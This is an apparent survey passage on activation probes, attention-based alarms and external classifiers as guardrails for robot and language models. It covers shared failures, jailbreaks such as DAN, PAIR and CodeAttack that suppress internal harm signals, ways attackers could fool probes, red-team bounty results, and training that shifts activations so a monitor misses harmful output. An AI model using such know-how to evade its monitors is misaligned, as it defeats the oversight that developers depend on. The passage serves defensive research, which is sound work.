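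In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla compared summaries of attention in $\pi_{0.5}$ with probes on its activations. The strongest predictor of failure was the confidence of a probe that reads the direction of the next movement, so attention may not be the best internal signal for predicting failure.

Attention can also reveal that a mobile robot has strayed from its route. Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, studied NaVILA, a model that follows instructions such as "walk past the sofa and turn left at the door". In a few of its 1,024 attention heads, attention moves along the instruction as the robot advances, from "sofa" to "door", but this pattern breaks down when the robot strays.

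The researchers selected three such "navigation heads" and measured their entropy, which is low when attention concentrates on a few words and high when it spreads out. The alarm compares the current entropy $E_t$ with its average over the last $W$ steps:

$$R_t = \frac{E_t}{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{W} E_{t-i}}$$

The alarm goes off if $R_t$ stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row, with $W = 10$. Since 0.95 is below 1, this can happen when attention fails to become more focused, even if it doesn't suddenly spread out.

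In unfamiliar simulated environments, the alarm based on the navigation heads caught 41.9% of the episodes in which the robot strayed and flagged 9.6% of the normal ones. A simple rule that checks whether the robot has stopped moving caught fewer deviations (29.6%) but also raised fewer false alarms (5.9%). Waiting nine steps reduces false alarms but delays the warning, and a typical deviation in the data lasted only nine or ten steps.

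### What the alarm sets off

After an alarm, Jeong and colleagues' robot returns to its last checkpoint, steered by a small separate model that avoids obstacles. In a crowded simulated test area, the robot collided in 10.6% of runs under this model's control. Responding to an alarm can therefore put the robot at risk of a collision, and a false alarm does so needlessly. Going back may not solve the problem either, because the guarded model can repeat its mistake if its internal context stays the same.

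An alarm can also trigger a defence that needs more computation, as in the cascades for language models. *RL²-VLA* (2026) uses SAFE to decide when a robot should replan. SAFE's scores separated successes from failures better than those of an external vision-language model, and SAFE took much less time to run than the guarded model.

*Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the idea to safety and security. One probe predicts where the robot will try to grasp, and attention maps identify the parts of the image that drive the next movement. Defences that need more computation run only if these checks indicate a policy violation, a wrong target or an uncertain movement. If the checks miss a danger, those defences don't run. In simulation, the method improved runtime by up to 40% compared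 with keeping the defences always on.

How a robot should respond depends on the kind of failure. It can retry a missed grasp, but it should stop immediately if a knife is slipping from its gripper. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a probe can identify the kind of failure as well as predict it. On unseen simulated tasks, the probe's top prediction was correct in 20% to 30% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. On a real robot, where chance is 20%, accuracy was 54% to 57% on familiar tasks and 16% to 22% on unseen ones. Such a probe therefore can't reliably indicate whether the robot should retry or stop on an unfamiliar task.

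## When do a model and its guardrail fail together?

A guardrail matters when the model it guards goes wrong, so safety depends on the conditional miss rate, the share of the model's own failures that the guardrail also misses. Developers usually measure the miss rate over all the harmful cases in a test set instead. Many of those cases would end safely without a guardrail, because the model refuses the request or the robot avoids the obstacle by itself.

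### Two guardrails with the same miss rate

Suppose a language model wrongly complies with 1% of harmful requests, and its guardrail misses 5% of harmful requests. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{guardrail misses} \mid \text{model fails})$$

If the two failures are independent, this is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. If the guardrail misses half of the cases in which the model fails, it is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. Both guardrails can have the same overall miss rate, as these figures for 10,000 harmful requests show:

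| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail misses among the 100 requests the model answers | 5 | 50 |
| Guardrail misses among the 9,900 requests the model refuses | 495 | 450 |
| Overall miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 5 | 50 |

The tenfold difference doesn't require a strong statistical link. In the second column, the correlation between the two kinds of failure is

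$$\rho = \frac{0.005 - 0.01 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx 0.21$$

Measuring the conditional miss rate takes a large test, because a good model rarely fails. If the model complies with 1% of harmful requests, researchers need 10,000 such requests to collect 100 failures. If the guardrail misses 5 of those 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

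Engineers have long dealt with this problem in backup systems and call it common-cause failure. For example, a backup pump adds little safety if a flood can stop both pumps. The safety standard IEC 61508 accounts for this with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. If each of two sensors fails 1% of the time and the beta factor is 10%, both fail together about 0.11% of the time (0.1% from common causes and 0.008% by coincidence). If their failures were independent, the figure would be 0.01%.

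Programs developed separately can still fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. Each program was reliable, but across a million test inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

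### When a robot reaches for the wrong object

KNOWS, the collision filter by Park and colleagues, protects every object except the one that a chosen attention head marks as the target. That head is also part of the computation that moves the arm, so one mistake can affect both the arm's movement and the filter. Park and colleagues did not test this case separately, so the following analysis is inferred from how the filter works.

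Suppose the instruction is "put the mug on the plate" and a wine glass stands next to the mug:

| Object with the most attention | Where the arm is heading | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | Mug | The arm can pick up the mug |
| Mug | Glass | The filter keeps the arm away from the glass |
| No clear leader | Glass | The filter keeps the arm away from everything |
| Glass | Mug | The filter keeps the arm away from the mug, so the task stalls |
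| Glass | Glass | Nothing keeps the arm away from the glass |

Only the last row describes a shared failure that can cause damage. In the second row, the filter works even though the model has failed. This is a real possibility, since Zhang, Li and colleagues found that attention in $\pi_{0.5}$ can follow an object to its new place while the arm returns to the old one.

The damage from the case in the last row depends on the object. A model that mistakes the glass for the mug will probably try to grasp it, which may do no harm, but grasping a full soup bowl by the rim could spill the soup.

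KNOWS protects the whole scene when no object has a clear lead in attention density. This fallback covers the third row but not the last, because the lead measures how concentrated the attention is, not whether it is on the right object. If the glass has a density of 0.050 and the mug 0.015, the lead is 0.035, and it would be the same if the two values were swapped.

Park and colleagues' recordings of successful and failed episodes point to the same limit. The share of attention on the correct target early in the episode separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.93, but computing this share requires knowing the correct target, and the filter doesn't have that information. The entropy of the attention, which can be computed without it, reached only 0.76. Requiring a larger lead would therefore prevent some shared failures, but would also stop the arm more often when the model is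 right.

The filter's object tracker is independent of the guarded model because it uses a separate segmentation model and a depth camera. It can locate the glass exactly even if the guarded model has confused the glass with the mug. But once the glass has become the exception, the object the arm is allowed to touch, the filter doesn't use its position to hold the arm back. The tracker therefore protects against errors about where objects are, but not against choosing the wrong object to touch.

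A second source of information about the target would help more. The whole-arm filter by Wilkinson and colleagues takes the target and destination from the task description, so it would still protect the glass. A designer could combine the two methods by using the instruction to list the permitted objects, here the mug and the plate, before the arm moves. The guardrail would then use attention only to choose between these two as the task progresses. This takes one slow step at the start and none in the control loop. The two sources could still fail together if the instruction is ambiguous, for example if there are two mugs on the table.

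It is unclear how often the wrong-target failure occurs, and Park and colleagues do not list it among the causes of the collisions that remained with KNOWS. Researchers could count these failures by recording, for each collision, whether the filter was exempting the object that the robot hit. If weaker models have more diffuse attention, as Park and colleagues suspect, the filter is likely to be least reliable on the models that most need it.

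### Harm that the activations do not show

The experimental evidence from language models is mixed. A probe cannot detect a concept that is missing from the activations. For example, the probe by He and colleagues did little better than guessing on requests in ciphers that the model could not read. This shared failure is mostly harmless, because a model that cannot read a request cannot answer it usefully. The dangerous requests are those that a model can answer even though its activations don't mark them as harmful.

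Activations separate safe from unsafe text better on some subjects than on others. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained linear probes on open models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 500 examples per subject. On finance and law, the probes on the Llama models reached an F1 above 0.90. Scores were about 0.8 on social media, and even the best models stayed in the low to mid-0.70s on hate speech that avoids explicit slurs. The researchers explain that such hate speech depends more on subtle meaning than on particular words. A low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, because a linear probe on one layer may fail to extract it, but a guardrail of this design would still miss many cases.

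### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can also comply with a harmful request although its activations do mark the request as harmful. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in the activations that controls refusal in 13 open chat models, but left open whether it stands for refusal or for harm. (According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, though those for safety refusals resemble one another.)

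*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that the software adds. Harmful requests that the model had accepted resembled other harmful requests at the first position, but resembled accepted harmless requests at the second. The activations at the end of the instruction thus reflected harmfulness, while those a few tokens later reflected whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

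To check that the directions have different effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" is an answer, not a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just trigger the words that models use when they refuse. It is therefore unclear what the refusal direction represents, but the evidence for a separate harmfulness signal doesn't depend on resolving that question.

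Zhao and colleagues then built a guardrail that classifies a request by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. They tested it on attacks that had already succeeded against the guarded model, so the guardrail's error rate on these attacks is its conditional miss rate. On requests that used persuasion to get past the model Qwen2, their guardrail was correct 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. The conditional miss rates were therefore 25% and 82.2%. If the model complied with 1% of such requests, 0.25% would get past both the model and the internal guardrail, and about 0.82% would get past both the model and Llama Guard 3.

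Persuasion was one of the categories where the internal guardrail did particularly well, so the gap between it and the separate classifier will usually be smaller. But the result shows that a classifier with its own weights can still fail together with the model. The persuasive wording misled both the model and the separate classifier, while the signal inside the model was less affected.

Whether a probe fails together with its model depends partly on the training labels. If engineers label requests by whether the model refused them, the probe may learn the refusal signal, which is absent when the model wrongly complies. Such a probe would miss the same harmful requests as the model. Engineers can avoid this by labeling requests as harmful or harmless regardless of the model's response, especially if the training data include harmful requests that the model accepted. The harmfulness direction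 also varies by type of risk, so the training data need examples of each type that the guardrail should catch.

### Signals that return during the answer

Some attacks weaken the harmfulness signal too. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that effective attacks noticeably reduced this signal in most of the models they studied. However, a larger reduction did not clearly make an attack more successful.

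Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the effect depends on the attack and on when one measures it. They compared three kinds of successful attack on Llama 3.1 8B, reading the activations before the answer and again during its first 32 tokens:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal, end of prompt | Refusal signal, end of prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN: telling the model to play a character without rules | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
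| PAIR: rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack: hiding the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A probe that measures only harmfulness in the prompt would probably detect the first attack and miss the other two. One that measures both signals might also detect the second. With CodeAttack, the prompt's activations were close to those of harmless prompts, so a probe on the prompt would probably fail along with the model. But while the model was writing its answer, its activations differed from those for harmless answers, even under CodeAttack.

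According to Chua and colleagues, the refusal signal returns too late to change how the model responds. A guardrail outside the model can still act on it by stopping the answer after a few dozen tokens, which is a reason to score the answer as well as the prompt. The researchers found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B, but they compared the average strength of the signals and didn't measure how many attacks a guardrail would catch at a given false positive rate. The attacks also targeted only the model, and an attacker who knows about the probe could try to suppress its signal during the answer as well.

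Earlier layers may offer another way to detect such attacks. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, describes an activation pattern that often persists earlier in the computation when an attack suppresses the final refusal signal. A small detector that reads several layers improved detection of several families of attacks on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, but encoded requests remained difficult to detect.

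### Anthropic's test of probes and classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran the largest test of how probes and external classifiers complement each other. They used the same set of about 7,000 weapons-related exchanges on which they had compared probe designs. The people who wrote these attacks had written none of the exchanges in the training data. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained enough harmful detail and the detector never flagged the exchange.

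The probe that reads every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks. The researchers combined it with the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 by averaging their raw scores. This combination let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than two external classifiers combined, which cost more to run. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they would on new data. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier, so the choice of weights doesn't explain the gain.

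To find out why the combination worked, the researchers calculated rank correlations between the detectors' scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two detectors rank the exchanges from least to most suspicious in the same order, and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two external classifiers, even though the probe had learned from labels produced by another classifier, which Anthropic had built from Claude Sonnet 4. Reading activations evidently leads to different scores from reading text, even with similar training.

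Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe and the classifier make more independent errors. The rank correlation supports this only indirectly, because it covers all the exchanges, not just those a detector missed. Two detectors could rank most attacks differently and still both give low scores to the same 20 attacks. The lower success rate of attacks against the combination is better evidence, since averaging can help only if one detector's score is high enough to make up for the other's low score.

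All of this concerns diversity between guardrails. Whether the probe fails when the guarded model fails is a separate question, and the 1.4% answers it only in part. A successful attack requires a harmful answer, so every success is a case in which both the model that wrote the answer and the detector failed. But Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether the 1.4% is a share of all exchanges or only of those with harmful answers. The difference could be large:

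| Share of the exchanges with a harmful answer | Conditional miss rate if 1.4% refers to all exchanges |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 14% |

It is also unclear which model wrote the answers. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, but the red-teaming rounds earlier in the paper targeted Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. If the answers came from one of those models, the test measures how well a probe on Sonnet 4 detects another model's failures. Sonnet 4 might have refused some of the same requests, and the probe might do worse on the ones Sonnet 4 would have answered.

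A more direct test would have Sonnet 4 respond to the attacks itself. Researchers would keep only the harmful answers, then count how many the probe missed, how many the external classifier missed and how many both missed. They would compare the first two counts to see which guardrail shares more failures with the model, and use the third to see how much a second guardrail adds.

### Separate models make similar mistakes

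An external classifier is usually built from a language model too, and language models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

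Different models also make similar errors on open-ended predictions. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what happens when one model judges another. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected if their errors were independent. An established measure is

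$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree in this way on 91%, then $k$ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence.

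They then had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

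Kim and colleagues found the same problem in models used as judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. A guardrail built from a language model could fail in a similar way, by passing a harmful answer for the same reason that the guarded model wrote it. These studies tested knowledge and forecasting, so they don't show how often this happens with harmful requests.

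Both teams also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, each fails less often, but a second model may catch a smaller share of the failures that remain. Choosing a classifier from another developer may not help much. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points in the collection with 71 models and by about 7 in the larger collection. Most of the overlap remained between models from different companies.

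## Can an attacker manipulate the internal signal?

The attacks that Zhao, Chua and their colleagues studied targeted only the guarded model, so any effect on its internal signals was incidental. An attacker who knows about the guardrail must get a useful harmful answer while keeping the score below the threshold.

If the guardrail is an external classifier, the attacker's text must have the right effect on two networks with different weights, the classifier and the guarded model. With a probe, the text passes through only the guarded model. Let $h(x)$ be the activations that this model computes for an input $x$. Both the model's answer and the probe's score, $w \cdot h(x) + b$, depend on $h(x)$, so a single change to the text can affect both.

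People can build inputs that mislead probes. In robotics, an object in the scene can draw a robot's attention. KNOWS, a collision filter, finds the arm's target through one attention head, so such an object could affect both how the arm moves and which object the filter lets it touch.

### Why evasion should be costly

When Anthropic announced its probe-based safeguards in January 2026, it argued that probes are harder to fool than output checks because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. The reasoning is that a model needs information about a dangerous subject to answer correctly and specifically. If an attacker's wording keeps that information out of the activations, the probe's score falls, but the answer also gets worse.

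Cunningham and colleagues measured this kind of loss for two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. They applied the same disguises to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with the first disguise and 49% with the second. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and about half under the second.

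The disguises were meant for classifiers that process text, so these figures don't measure how much of the model's ability an attacker would lose by evading a probe. The figures also differ widely, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find new disguises that preserve more of that ability.

The main objection to the argument is that a linear probe measures only one trace of the information the model uses. Suppose two numbers in an activation vector both rise when a request is harmful, and the model can use either of them to write its answer. A probe has the weights $(1, 0)$ and $b = -2$, and flags any score above 0:

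| Activations | Score of this probe | Score of a second probe with weights $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original request: $(3, 3)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded request: $(1.5, 3)$ | −0.5 | 1 |

The reworded request gets past the first probe, although the second number still contains all the information the model needs. Combining several layers or adding a separate classifier makes such gaps less likely. The attacker also controls only the words, not the activations, so they have to find wording that produces this effect.

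In their 2025 comparison of probes and classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model being attacked.

### What the attacker can observe

When a high score leads to a later review instead of a block, an attacker sees only the model's answers. The attacker can tell whether the model complied, but not whether the guardrail flagged the conversation, and so gets no feedback for learning to evade the guardrail. Anthropic uses offline monitoring of this general kind alongside its classifiers.

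Other attackers can also see when the system blocks them, which tells them which side of the threshold an input fell on. Kramár and colleagues tested how much this feedback helps an automated attacker. A language model had up to ten turns to obtain a harmful answer from Gemini. After each turn, it received feedback on whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The researchers ran this 20 times for each of 100 requests.

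They compared the results with simply repeating the first turn. If a share $p$ of first turns succeeds for a given request, the chance of at least one success in $T$ independent attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $T = 10$, this is about 89%. Averaged over the 100 requests, independent repetition worked better than learning from feedback. When the attacker was shown examples from other runs, feedback had a negligible advantage over repetition. A skilled person might make better use of feedback, but the result suggests that a defender should worry about repeated attempts as well as what a block reveals.

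An attacker who has the model's weights can remove the guardrail, because the two are separate. According to Anthropic, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. A probe therefore protects a service that its operator controls, not a stolen or published copy of the model. But if the service runs on an open model, outsiders can study the activations that the probe uses, even if the probe itself stays secret.

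A robot's operator usually holds the weights and wants the guardrail to work, while the attacker may control only what appears in front of the camera.

### People against Anthropic's full system

Anthropic tested its production system, which combines a probe with an external classifier, against human attackers. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants in a bounty programme API access to the guarded model. Participants had to find a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Rewards went up to $35,000.

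Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

The production system faced about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The team had tested its three earlier designs in a similar way:

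| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that it is more robust than the cascade without a probe. If its true rate were the same as that cascade's, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be a 48% chance of finding at most one. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but they are not, because people refine an idea over hours. The rates are also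 harder to compare because the systems guarded different models and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

A zero in the last column doesn't rule out such an attack. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

These results are for the probe and the classifier together, on a model that also refuses many requests by itself, but they still provide some evidence about the probe. Cunningham and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 paper that if an attacker can make the first stage of a cascade confident that a text is harmless, the stronger classifier never checks it. An attack on the production system could thus have succeeded by keeping only the probe's score low, if the model complied. Participants rarely managed this across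 most of the questions.

The low threshold for escalation probably helped. The 5.5% of ordinary exchanges with the highest probe scores all go to the classifier, so an attack has to score lower than those to avoid it. A probe used without a classifier would need a much higher threshold to avoid refusing many harmless requests, which would make it easier to get past.

### Automated attacks on Google's detectors

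Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors individually on two sets of attacks. The first set has about 17,000 test cases, made by applying publicly known jailbreak methods to harmful cybersecurity prompts. The second has 431, made by having Gemini 2.5 Pro reword harmful requests. Rewording can accidentally make a request harmless, so a grading model checked that Gemini's response to the reworded request was at least as harmful as the response that a version without safety training gave to the original.

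The last column of the table shows how often each detector flagged harmless conversations about security that ran over several turns.

| Detector | Known attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe (maximum of rolling means) | 2.41% | 42.46% | 11.48% |
| Same probe, with the maximum per head at test time | 3.58% | 22.97% | 11.48% |
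| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.74% | 20.65% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.64% | 33.87% | 13.11% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 2.95% | 14.15% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe, with the maximum per head at test time | 0.8% | 3.94% | 70.49% |

The selected probe missed far fewer known attacks than either language model, but about twice as many reworded attacks as Flash. Good results on a fixed collection of old attacks are therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch new ones. The weakness doesn't affect all probes equally, though, since changing only how the selected probe combines its token scores brought it close to Flash on reworded attacks.

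The two probes that missed the fewest reworded attacks also flagged most of the harmless conversations, so they would be unsuitable for refusing requests. Giving missed attacks less weight when choosing the threshold lowered the selected probe's false positive rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.7% to 0.21%, but raised its miss rate on reworded attacks from 42.46% to 69.61%.

The attacking model had only one turn per request in this test, and every detector faced the same prompts. An attacker who spent many hours on one detector might do better. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

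### Why the two results are compatible

Google's miss rate of 42.46% and Anthropic's single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measure different things. Google's figure is the share of individual harmful prompts that one detector missed. Anthropic's is the number of strategies that produced detailed answers to at least six of eight questions, divided by all attempts, including those that failed early.

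Requiring several successes makes a large difference by itself. If a detector missed each question independently with a probability of 42.46%, one attempt at all eight would succeed on six or more about 6.7% of the time. With Flash's miss rate of 20.65%, this would happen about 0.15% of the time. Real attacks don't meet these assumptions, because a strategy that works on one question often works on others, and an attacker can retry the questions that failed. The example only shows that the miss rate per prompt can be very different from the rate of finding broad attacks.

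Anthropic's system also had more chances to catch an attack than Google's. Google's selected probe scored only the prompt. Anthropic's probe kept scoring the exchange as the model wrote its answer, and an external classifier checked the exchanges that the probe escalated. Chua and colleagues found that signals an attack suppresses in the prompt can return during the answer.

In cybersecurity, it is also harder to set a threshold that catches disguised attacks without flagging legitimate work, because harmful requests closely resemble the everyday work of programmers and defenders. Neither team tested the other's system, so the two studies can't show which design is more robust.

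### What each team does about it

Google's main defense is a cascade, in which a language model checks prompts that get an inconclusive score from the probe. Kramár and colleagues expect language models to handle unfamiliar inputs better than probes do. However, the cascade helps only if an attack leaves the score inconclusive, because a prompt with a very low score passes without a second check. The researchers also recommend combining probes with measures that act on users, not just on single prompts, and suggest training probes on the model's answers.

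They prefer fixed thresholds to a system that chooses at random between two policies. Random choice can give better accuracy at some budgets, but it would let a persistent user retry until the outcome was favourable.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a classifier should see the request and the answer together, and that probes and external classifiers should contribute to the same decision. They also found that software bugs can let attackers past even a good classifier, so developers need to test the whole system and not just its parts. Regular testing by people is still necessary because a team that relies on synthetic tests may build safeguards that work only on those tests.

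Anthropic has since automated part of this work. For the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, it repeatedly added attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers to the classifiers' training data. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. Anthropic considers the resulting safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to bypass.

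Because some attacks will succeed, Anthropic also runs a programme for security researchers to report them, and has proposed rating their severity from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much an attack adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and for others to discover. For example, an attack that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects that flaw.

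Classifiers are only one layer of this defence, alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Making that layer stricter inconveniences ordinary users. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, the system flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

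## How can training change what a probe reads?

Training changes the guarded model itself, whereas an outside attacker can change only the input. A probe fitted before the training may therefore misread the model's new activations. Even routine updates can shift activations in this way, which is called representation drift. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) raises the problem for fine-tuning and for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits.

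The pressure on the probe is more direct when developers make its score part of the training objective, for example to discourage harmful answers.

### Two ways to lower the same penalty

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $\mathcal{R}$ the loss on the task and $\Omega$ the average probe score of the model's outputs. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

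The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. If the model writes output $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ and the probe gives it the score $s_\theta(y)$, the penalty is $\Omega = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,s_\theta(y)$. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule splits the gradient in two:

$$\nabla\Omega = \underbrace{\sum_y s_\theta(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)}_{\text{changes which outputs the model writes}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla s_\theta(y)}_{\text{changes the activations behind an output}}$$

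This is a simplified version of a result by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. Suppose a model gives either a harmless answer, which scores 0.1, or a harmful one, which scores 0.9:

| | Share of harmful answers | Score of a harmful answer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.9 | 0.50 |
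| Harmful answers become rarer | 10% | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Activations change | 50% | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The last row has the lowest penalty, although half the answers are still harmful. If the task rewards the unwanted behaviour, as in reward hacking, making that behaviour rarer also lowers the task reward, while changing the activations may not lower it at all.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), Libon and colleagues use both parts of the gradient. For a single probe, their penalty on each token is $\max(0, 1 + z)$, where $z$ is the raw score. A token that scores 2 gets a penalty of 3. A token gets no penalty if its activation is far enough on the safe side of the boundary to score −1 or less, whatever the text contains.

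Developers can remove the second part of the gradient by detaching the score. The software treats a detached score as a plain number, like an ordinary reward, and sends no gradient through the activations that produced it. But the first part still changes the weights, and those weights compute the activations. An update that makes one harmful answer rarer may, as a side effect, lower the probe's score for another from 0.9 to 0.7. Later updates then penalise that answer less, so the probe's error can grow even though no gradient passes through its score.

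A probe can read the activations of a frozen copy, an earlier version of the model that stays unchanged, as the copy processes the trained model's text. Any given text then always gets the same score. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Features as Rewards* to train the open model Gemma 3 12B to correct its own factual errors. The copy protects the training signal, but the trained model's activations can still drift, so a guardrail that reads them after deployment needs a separate test.

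### The concept moves

Suppose harmful text adds a signal of length 2 to the activations, in the direction $(1, 0)$ that the probe reads. The guardrail flags any reading above 1.5. If training rotates the signal by 60°, it becomes $(1, 1.73)$. Its length is still 2, but its projection onto the old direction is $2\cos 60° = 1$, so the guardrail misses it. A probe refitted to the new direction recovers the full 2.

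Rotation alone doesn't prove a probe has failed. If the signal had also grown to $(2, 3.46)$, it would have rotated by the same 60° but still projected to 2. Fel and colleagues observed such cases, where the average difference between harmful and harmless activations rotated a long way while the old probe kept working.

A probe can also fail without any rotation. Suppose harmful texts score 2, harmless ones −2, and the threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 3, the scores become −1 and −5, and the guardrail flags nothing. The AUROC is still 1, because every harmful text still scores above every harmless one, so the developers only need to adjust the threshold. Libon and colleagues saw this kind of shift when they trained against a probe they never updated.

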